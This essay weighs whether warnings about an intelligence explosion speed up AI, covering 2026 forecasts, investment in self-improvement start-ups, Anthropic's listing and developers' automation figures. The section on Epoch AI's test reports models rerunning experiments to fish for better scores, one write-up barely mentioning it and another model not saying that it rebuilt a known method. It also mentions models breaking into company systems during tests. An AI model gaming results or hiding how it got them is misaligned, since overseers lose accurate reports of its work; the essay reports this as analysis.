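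| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in 2030 | Automated coder in early 2032, AGI in 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

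Within months of those headlines, the group began moving its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought the group's medians for an automated coder forward by about a year and a half. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%.

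In November the authors changed their minds much more sharply. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR is right, AI is accelerating AI research by an amount the scenario reached only five months later. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Everyone who wrote the update now expects one in 2027.

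Progress in 2026 has therefore overturned the verdict that the scenario was postponed. A superhuman AI researcher is not yet AGI, and the year in the title has not begun, so "AI 2027" may still turn out to be too early. But Marcus was wrong to treat the later dates as final. Most other forecasters underestimated progress by more than he did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and specialist forecasters had all expected too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they overestimated progress only slightly.

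The new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, a condition that a policymaker could easily miss. Until August 2026, Lifland and his colleagues had not made clear whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention, and they admitted that some of the group had been leaving it out. They now say their forecasts describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An official who reads "2027" as a date that nobody can change has misunderstood the forecast in the way that Huang feared.

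## Do warnings of an intelligence explosion help to raise money?

Investors have been quicker than governments to fund self-improving AI. They put more than $3 billion into start-ups working on recursive self-improvement in the six months to mid-October 2026, according to *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In November Anthropic, which had warned about recursive self-improvement in June, raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing in history. But the start-ups made their own case to investors, and Anthropic's customers were already paying it more than $5 billion a month, so the warnings may have done little to raise either sum.

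### Why a small chance can justify a large stake

In most industries, rivals eventually copy a company that gets ahead. In an intelligence explosion, the leader's automated researchers might instead widen its lead until nobody could catch up. An investor who believes this will pay a lot for a small chance of owning part of the winner.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the lead being permanent. Suppose an investor can buy 5% of a new laboratory for $1 billion. The laboratory has a 2% chance of winning, and if it loses, the stake is worthless. If rivals could catch up within a few years, the winner might be worth $200 billion, so the expected value of the stake would be

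0.02 × 0.05 × $200 billion = $0.2 billion

This is a fifth of what the investor paid. If nobody could ever catch up, the winner might be worth $5 trillion, and the expected value would be

0.02 × 0.05 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

The laboratory is no more likely to win than before, but the stake is now worth five times its price. The investor would break even on a prize that size with only a 0.4% chance of winning.

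The danger makes the investment only a little less attractive. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the winner's AI had a 25% chance of doing so, the expected value of the stake would fall to $3.75 billion, which is still a bargain. The investor would die too, but as in Tan's model of preemption, that does not deter someone who expects another company to build the same system anyway.

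This reasoning is weak because nobody can measure the 2% or the $5 trillion, so a persuasive founder can justify almost any price by raising one of them. If 100 laboratories each claim a 2% chance of being the one winner, at least half of the claims must be too high. The winner's owners might also never receive the money. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of AGI, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks facing Anthropic's investors.

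### What developers promise

In 2023 Anthropic reportedly told investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By 2024 Amodei had raised $7.3 billion for the company, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, though nobody can say how much of it investors gave because of that argument.

The prediction has not come true so far. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026 because its models had lost some of their practical advantage. Anthropic had been the leader a few months earlier. If companies can still overtake one another, either the loop is not yet strong enough to make a lead permanent or several companies are benefiting from it at once.

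Anthropic nevertheless made a similar argument in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" as the core of its business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not do this. In June, Anthropic had warned the public about the same development that it told investors it needed. *When AI builds itself* used the same phrase for a future stage in which AI agents might build and train models themselves, and said that full recursive self-improvement might make it harder for people to keep control.

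The warning can still be honest, because something can be both profitable and dangerous. But this is a problem for anyone who hopes the warning will deter investors. Investors can read about the danger and the profits in the same document, and they would face the danger even if they didn't buy, but would miss out on the profits.

### Start-ups that sell the loop itself

Some new companies have little to offer investors except the prospect of self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence, led by the AI researcher Richard Socher, had raised $650 million when it came out of secrecy. Huxiu puts its valuation at nearly $4.7 billion and says it has not yet produced results that outsiders can verify. Huxiu also reports that no company in this group has made the full self-improvement loop work.

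| Start-up | Known for | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Its founder, David Silver, was a main developer of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players | $1.1 billion in its first round |
| Discovery Loop | Its co-founder Jeff Dean was chief scientist at Google DeepMind | $1 billion in its first round |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Its eight co-founders have all run large AI projects | $650 million |
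| Mirendil | Its valuation rose very quickly | Went from a $1 billion valuation to talks at $5 billion within a quarter |

Chinese investors are backing the same idea. Huxiu reports that one start-up, Chaoyan Intelligence, raised nearly 400 million yuan in two rounds within three months of its founding, and that a state-backed fund in Shanghai has invested in several such companies. People concerned about attention hazards fear that governments will pay for self-improving AI, and the Shanghai fund is already doing so with public money, though on a far smaller scale than a national project.

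Huxiu attributes the rush mostly to commercial motives. Investors worried that making models bigger was bringing diminishing gains, and they saw self-improvement as the boldest candidate for the next source of growth. They also wanted to buy in while prices were low and to back famous researchers who had left the big laboratories. Engineers had also begun to turn the idea into working systems, so investors weren't relying on theory alone.

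The timing gives a rough test of whether the developers' own warnings set off the rush. Huxiu counts more than $5 billion from January to mid-October, including the $3 billion from the last six months. That leaves about $2 billion for the first three and a half months, before Anthropic's warnings in May and June. Investors therefore committed roughly $500 million to $600 million a month in both periods. These figures show no sign of a surge after the warnings, though both totals are incomplete and a single large deal could change the comparison.

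Once these start-ups raise money, they can spend it quickly. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reports that Recursive committed about two-thirds of its $650 million to computing power from Amazon and said that any later deals of this kind would be larger. The deal gives the field more computing power if Amazon responds by building more data centres, but not if Recursive just outbids other developers for scarce chips.

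### The Situational Awareness fund

The clearest example of fundraising that followed a warning from outside the big developers is the investment fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner started in 2024 and named after his essays. In an interview that year, quoted by Dubach, he said, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". He meant that share prices did not yet reflect what he expected AI to do, so people who bought the right shares before other investors realized this could make very large profits.

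According to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026), the fund assumed that more powerful AI would need far more chips, memory, data centres and electricity, and bought shares in companies that supply them. It also bet that shares in software companies such as Adobe would fall. This strategy depends little on an intelligence explosion, and not at all on Aschenbrenner's other main claim, that such an explosion would be dangerous. Ordinary growth in the use of AI would also increase demand for data centres.

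The fund grew to a peak of $45 billion and then nearly collapsed. It had borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets, and when AI shares fell in July 2026, its banks demanded more cash or collateral. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund had to sell all its publicly traded shares to the investment firm Citadel, leaving about $10 billion, mostly in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that it sold a substantial portion of those shares rather than all of them.

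The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investment of $100 in January would therefore have grown to about $540 by the end of June and fallen to $188.50 three months later.

The latest disclosure covers 30 September, after the fund had started buying public shares again. The fund's largest reported stake was more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. It had smaller stakes in Cleanspark ($39 million), IREN ($21 million), Bitdeer ($20 million) and Fermi ($11 million), plus options that would pay off if certain chip, cloud and power companies rose. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, cautions that the drop in reported holdings may not be a real retreat from AI. Such filings leave out private companies, and Anthropic had been the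 fund's largest private investment. They also show holdings on only one day, so outsiders don't know whether the fund still owned SharonAI when its shares fell 58% in October.

Aschenbrenner's essays clearly helped him to become a prominent investor, though his early returns also drew attention. It is much less clear that the fund sped up AI. The $45 billion included investment gains, so not all of it was new money from his readers. And when a fund buys shares on the stock market, the money usually goes to the previous owner, not the company. The company benefits indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. But Faber noted in July that a forced sale could hurt the same companies that investors' enthusiasm had helped.

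### Anthropic's warnings and its listing

Critics of Anthropic point to the timing of its warnings in 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early May | Jack Clark forecasts a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 |
| 1 June | Anthropic announces that it has confidentially filed a draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes "When AI builds itself" and calls for a way to coordinate a global pause |
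| September | Amodei warns that within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic sells shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion |

The filing and the call for a pause were only three days apart, which looks suspicious, as Scientific American pointed out. But the announcement of the filing (Anthropic, 2026) set no price and offered no shares, and the public could not buy any for another five months. Private investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion before the June warning, so that warning cannot explain the price they paid. Clark had already made his forecast in May, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Anthropic warns about AI so often that it will nearly always have issued a warning shortly before or after raising money.

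The prospectus is better evidence, because Anthropic wrote it for investors. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls Anthropic's risk disclosures the wildest in the history of stock market listings. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that badly behaved models could undermine that work.

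Mowshowitz had the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic mentioned the risk of extinction only briefly, played it down and tried to sound like a normal company. The two impressions are compatible, because language that is mild for Anthropic can still shock Wall Street, and many of the 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as computing contracts and key staff. The law also requires companies to disclose serious risks, and doing so gives them some protection if shareholders later sue.

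Anthropic played down the risk of extinction in the document meant to sell its shares, which suggests that fear of extinction doesn't help to sell them. It did promote its own carefulness. The founders told investors in a letter that they created the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay observes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that, before the first day of trading, Amodei said it would make a "gigantic difference" whether people neglected safety or were obsessed with it. A warning that AI is dangerous makes a careful developer look more valuable, even if it doesn't make AI a better investment.

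### Is talk of danger marketing?

The charge is older than any of these events. Axios noted in its 2024 column that people who fear AI and people who celebrate it both describe it as unimaginably powerful. Its technology editor, Scott Rosenberg, called this a self-serving view that puts the developers' work at the centre of the universe. The technology analysis firm Constellation Research called Anthropic's essays "marketing gold" in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* and suggested that the industry needs somebody to keep people believing in AI's rapid progress.

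Critics have made the same charge against outsiders. One described "AI 2027" as an investor pitch for OpenAI, even though its lead author had resigned from the company and criticised it publicly. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year when the scenario was published, so it needed investors to believe that future AI would earn far more than current products. In the scenario, a company much like OpenAI is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Such a forecast could help a founder raise money, even though the people who made it hoped it would be wrong.

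The reply is that a company that advertises by frightening people also harms itself. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic told investors that a safety failure could bring regulation and damage its reputation, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also disclosed that four of its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which investigators and lawyers could use against it. Constellation Research's mocking piece also mentions how angry the public had become at talk of replacing human workers.

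Some of Anthropic's troubles are weaker evidence for this reply than they seem. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute began because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It therefore shows that the company's principles can lose it business, but not that its warnings do.

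The founders' finances do not make their motives clear. All seven say they will give away 80% of their shares, which would be $112 billion at the listing price. They would still keep an average of $4 billion each, and someone who plans to give money away may want to make as much as possible.

### How much would investors have paid anyway?

Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from $4.8 billion (Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a commentary based on press reports) to $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead in June largely to an early focus on business customers.

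Investors paid less for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue as the warnings became louder, whereas they should have paid more if the warnings were pushing up the price. In June, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, what would justify a valuation of $965 billion, which was about 50 times Anthropic's revenue, taking the first quarter as typical of a whole year. The $1.5 trillion valuation at the listing was about 22 times revenue on the same basis, using the third quarter. The ratio may have fallen for other reasons, such as slower growth in the third quarter and a drop in AI shares in October, so the fall does not prove that the warnings had no effect. But the growth in Anthropic's sales is enough to explain the rise in its valuation.

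The level of the price depends on beliefs about the future, but not necessarily on belief in an intelligence explosion. If investors would pay eight times annual revenue for a large, established technology company, Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion with revenue of about $188 billion a year, which is 2.8 times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, as it did in the third, Anthropic would get there in less than nine months. An optimist could therefore justify the price by expecting a few more good quarters, while a pessimist could doubt that growth will continue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* quotes one observer who attributed the first day's sharp swings to "wildly different opinions" about future profits.

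Ordinary competition explains much of the remaining demand for money. Anthropic has committed at least $750 billion to computing power, and in June Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. A company in this position must raise money to keep its customers, whether or not its leaders expect an intelligence explosion. Much of what Anthropic raised has yet to affect AI development. Mowshowitz calculates that even before the listing, the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

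Revenue cannot explain the investment in start-ups such as Recursive, which have yet to show that their technology works. Their investors are paying for the prospect that AI will speed up its own development. But they heard about that prospect from well-known founders, at a time when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code. Yudkowsky and Bostrom helped to develop the theory that these founders now pitch to investors, and the name Recursive Superintelligence combines two terms that their work made familiar. An investor could still have learned everything relevant from the developers' own announcements.

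The money that outsiders' warnings brought in is easiest to find among the early backers of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sums were tiny by later standards. The first large funding round that Tallinn led for Anthropic brought in about 0.15% of what the company raised in November 2026. But in 2021 Anthropic had no product to sell, so few investors would have judged it by its revenue.

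## Do outside warnings tell AI developers anything they do not know?

The companies closest to automating AI research have said publicly that they are trying to do it. People who warn of an intelligence explosion can therefore reply to critics that warnings cannot alert these companies to a goal they have already announced. This redundancy argument challenges the first part of the accusation, that warnings reach actors who would not otherwise have noticed the possibility. Its strength depends on what each company already intended when a warning came out, and on who else read it.

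### What the developers have announced

OpenAI has been the most specific. In October 2025 Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented two goals on a livestream. In a recap quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Altman described the goals as an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman gave the 2028 goal in reply to a question about when AGI would arrive, after complaining that the term had become "hugely overloaded". According to The Decoder, Pachocki described the 2028 system as fully autonomous and able to run its own research projects.

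On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as AI that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target date for the full researcher is still March 2028, but it now describes that system as able to work under human supervision. This sounds more cautious than Pachocki's description, although a system that can work under supervision might also be able to work without it.

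Anthropic's aims are just as public but less tied to a date. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Jack Clark's forecast that a model would probably train its own successor by the end of 2028 was not a company target. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Google DeepMind checks its models against two thresholds, one for automating machine-learning research and one for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, the company listed both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 30% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by late 2027.

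Less evidence is available about Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. Neither company is known for setting a dated target like OpenAI's.

OpenAI announced its dates after "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" appeared, so the dates alone cannot prove that the company learned nothing from those warnings. Other evidence suggests that the idea was already familiar inside the companies. A journalist at The Information wrote after the livestream that an automated AI researcher had been "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI for quite a while". Anthropic's leaked 2023 pitch to investors mentioned a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI before they wrote their forecasts. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "AI 2027" seemed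 "less wild" to people at the leading companies, because many of them expected something like it to happen.

### How far automation has gone

Developers also know more than outsiders about how well the plan is working. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures, including that Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

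*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. The company took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's role on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No task reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

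In February the share that Claude led had been below 1%. The steep rise since then may exaggerate how much Claude's abilities changed. If many tasks were just below the threshold between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement would have moved many of them over it at once. Another weakness is that Claude did the grading, although Anthropic used a separate copy.

For well-defined tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reached this estimate by spending 11 weeks examining performance data, staffing, computing power and surveys at the company, and interviewing about 15 employees. On a simple reading of the estimate, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

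The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the humans worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

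These figures measure activity, and a day of agent time is not necessarily a day of useful research. OpenAI acknowledges that it had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain some of the extra experiments, and that overall progress will probably be slower than these figures suggest. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern also depends on the company's own metrics.

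AI has done less well in tests of whether it can do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way to train language models. They had to beat a recent method, developed by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

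On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch AI credited it with only 15%, because its method slowed training and some of the gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement. It also repeated runs this way, which it described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but its write-up barely mentioned this.

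Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match it. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, partly rebuilt the human method without saying so. This suggests that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two earlier case studies that suggest the same. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

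These failures are compatible with Anthropic's 26%. Claude led tasks that people had chosen and supervised, while the models in Epoch AI's test had to manage a whole project without help. Epoch AI also used only one human innovation, and another might have been easier or harder.

The people who give warnings mostly get their information from developers, which supports the redundancy argument. When Chan and colleagues urged heads of government in September to prepare for an intelligence explosion, their evidence included Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's report that its systems routinely completed tasks lasting days. Anthropic could not have learned from their warning that its own research was becoming automated.

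Outsiders can still tell a developer something about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Epoch AI's sceptical result may be more useful to a developer than any warning, since it shows where automated researchers fail and gives developers a test for measuring improvement. People worried about speeding up AI should arguably be more concerned about good benchmarks than about more essays on the intelligence explosion.

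### How much time could a warning save a developer?

A rough formula shows how the answer depends on who hears a warning and when:

months of speed-up = chance that the warning was the first notice × months of earlier notice × the actor's share of progress

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Actor | Chance of first notice | Months of earlier notice | Share of progress | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
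| An early founder, when few people take AGI seriously | 0.5 | 24 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| A leading developer today | 0.05 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.03 months, or about a day |
| A slower firm today | 0.2 | 12 | 0.05 | 0.12 months, or nearly four days |
| A government that starts a national project | 0.3 | 12 | 0.25 | 0.9 months, or about four weeks |

Warning an early founder has 200 times the effect of warning a leading developer today. The size of the early effect depends on the extreme assumption that one founder ends up responsible for half of all progress. With a share of 10%, the effect would shrink from six months to 1.2. The share should also count only progress that nobody else would have made, which is less than the actor's visible contribution.

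Warnings to governments may now do more harm than warnings to leading developers. In the table's example, a warning to one government speeds AI up 30 times as much as a warning to a leading developer, because the government is more likely to be hearing something new and can pay for a lot of research. But this is only true if the government responds by building AI. If there is a 60% chance that it does, and a 40% chance that it slows AI down by the same amount, the expected speed-up is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.18 months, or five or six days. If the government were more likely to respond with restraint, the warning would slow AI down on average.

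A more serious weakness of the formula is that it counts only the first time a developer notices an idea, whereas an attention hazard can involve a familiar one. A company that already hopes to automate its research might give the project twice as many chips after a respected outsider calls such automation the decisive step. This possibility weakens the redundancy argument but does not defeat it, because a company that has publicly committed to a date and measures its progress towards it has probably already decided that the project is important.

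### Who still has something to learn

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the reason for writing "AI 2027" was "to sort of wake up the world". AI company leaders such as Altman and Dario Amodei were saying openly that they would soon build AI far beyond human ability, but he thought people could easily dismiss this as marketing. He wanted people to see that many researchers believed the claim, and that the companies planned to automate AI research first to go faster.

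Kokotajlo's aim of informing governments and the public limits how far he can use the redundancy argument. If the scenario was worth writing because they did not know what developers were planning, they learned something new from it, and some of them might have wanted to join in. He can consistently say that developers learned nothing from it, but he needs a separate argument that better-informed governments will be more careful. He expected governments to become alarmed in any case, and eventually to regard an intelligence explosion in a rival country as a threat to their existence.

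Foreign-policy specialists were still learning from such warnings in 2026. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, presented Anthropic's June account as evidence that self-improvement was approaching at an astonishing rate, and said the company had understated the danger. Its readers include the kind of officials Karnofsky worried about. But the news came from a developer, so it would have reached them even if every outside critic had kept quiet.

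Smaller organisations are also taking up the subject. OpenRSI, an early-stage project whose partners and advisers come from several American universities and IBM Research, is building a public benchmark for AI agents that improve AI models. It aims to let more people take part in recursive self-improvement and share the benefits. Each run of one sample task uses more than 18,000 hours on high-end AI chips, about six times what Epoch AI gave each model. There is no sign that a warning prompted OpenRSI, but the project shows the goal has spread well beyond the companies that already had it.

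Rival developers can learn a great deal from one another, but mostly about methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In Bostrom's terms, it was guarding against a data hazard. Outsiders who write about an intelligence explosion usually have no such details to reveal, but an evaluator with privileged access does. That is a reason for careful redaction, though redaction also makes it harder for the public to check the evaluator's conclusions.

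### Did the targets come from earlier warnings?

A critic can accept that OpenAI learned nothing from "AI 2027" but argue that earlier warnings may have helped inspire its goal of automating AI research. People who feared AI knew the terms "recursive self-improvement" and "superintelligence" long before companies put them in their plans. OpenAI's founders had read some of the people who warned about a sudden intelligence explosion, and were discussing one within weeks of launching the company. If those warnings did help inspire the goal, later warnings are redundant only because developers had already taken the idea from earlier ones.

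This is plausible for the idea that self-improvement would be the decisive event in AI, but less convincing for the practice of using AI to build AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Programmers routinely automate their own work, and a company selling a coding tool would naturally give it to its own staff. Developers would probably have arrived at something like Anthropic's present way of working without having heard of I. J. Good, though they might not have described it as a loop that could decide the future, or set a date for completing that loop.

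The redundancy argument is therefore much stronger for warnings published since about 2023 than for those of the 2000s. Someone who warns today is not to blame for what people did with Yudkowsky's essays 20 years ago, but the argument is not a blanket defense of all such warnings.

AI companies already know the dangers of AI speeding up its own development, as well as the benefits. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If an outside warning can't tempt developers because they already know the benefits, it probably can't restrain them by describing the risks either. To change what developers do, outsiders have to put pressure on them.

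### The November 2026 statement

A public statement of 18 November 2026 was an attempt at such pressure. Its signatories condemned Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement and called on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence and reject its reckless bid for technological dominance". They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the historian Rutger Bregman, Nobel laureates, Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, and co-founders of two AI companies, Igor Babuschkin of xAI and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, which the institute announced in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

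Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre suggested that Anthropic was unaware of the danger. Tegmark accused its executives of warning the public about human extinction while telling prospective investors that self-improvement was their "competitive advantage". Aguirre wanted the company to stop the drive for self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

The evidence for a gap between Anthropic's words and actions is substantial. The institute cites the 2023 pitch to investors and a passage in the prospectus saying that Anthropic might imminently meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. It also cites METR's finding that progress had nearly doubled, but omits METR's wide range of uncertainty. Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is the most guilty AI company is harder to support, since OpenAI had publicly set a date for a fully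 automated researcher more than a year earlier. Anthropic may have attracted more blame partly because it had published more about what it was doing.

The statement could itself have been an attention hazard. It came out the day before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Tegmark asked prospective buyers to consider whether the return was worth risking the lives of their loved ones, and in doing so reminded them that the company regarded self-improvement as an advantage over its rivals. But Anthropic had told investors this in its prospectus three weeks earlier, and the price of $1.5 trillion reflected months of reporting about the company. The statement is unlikely to have attracted money that Anthropic would not otherwise have raised, and it evidently did not stop the sale.

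Persuading one developer to hold back would help less if its researchers moved to other work. In August, for example, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, the computing power going to one kind of Astra training fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total barely changed. A company-wide ban on automated research might leave fewer alternatives than this restriction, which covered only one group of models. Aguirre's demand for laws covering competitors addresses a similar problem between companies.

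In early December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because alignment remained uncertain, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan ruled out only unsupervised self-improvement, whereas Aguirre wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement. The two positions would be close in practice if people could reliably supervise research as AI took over more of it. Aguirre doubts that they can, and told the Associated Press that AI's share of the research was moving closer and closer to full autonomy.

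## Do governments respond differently when AI developers give the warning?

Outsiders such as Aguirre can only put pressure on AI developers, but in 2026 developers began asking governments for help slowing down. Between June and November, Anthropic, more than 1,100 employees of rival companies and a group of leading scientists all warned that AI might soon speed up its own development. Some governments responded with caution, while the United States mostly insisted that it had to keep going. The warnings were not the only thing officials had to consider, because AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the same months.

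### Why the messenger may matter

A developer knows things that outsiders can only guess, such as what its unreleased models can do, and giving a warning may harm its own interests. Officials therefore have some reason to take its warning more seriously than one from someone who has never trained a large model.

But a developer may also gain from the rules that follow. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A large AI company can afford audits that a start-up cannot, so a strict law might protect it from competition.

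A made-up example shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that automated AI research is seriously dangerous, then hears a warning. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the messenger was to give it if the danger was serious than if it was not.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | Official's belief afterwards |
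|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with little inside information | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A developer with nothing to gain | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| A developer that might profit from new rules | 80% | 50% | 29% |

For the developer with nothing to gain, the calculation is

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

An AI developer's inside knowledge makes its warning far more persuasive to a government official than an outsider's. But the warning loses nearly all of that advantage if the official suspects the company might well have given it regardless of what it knew.

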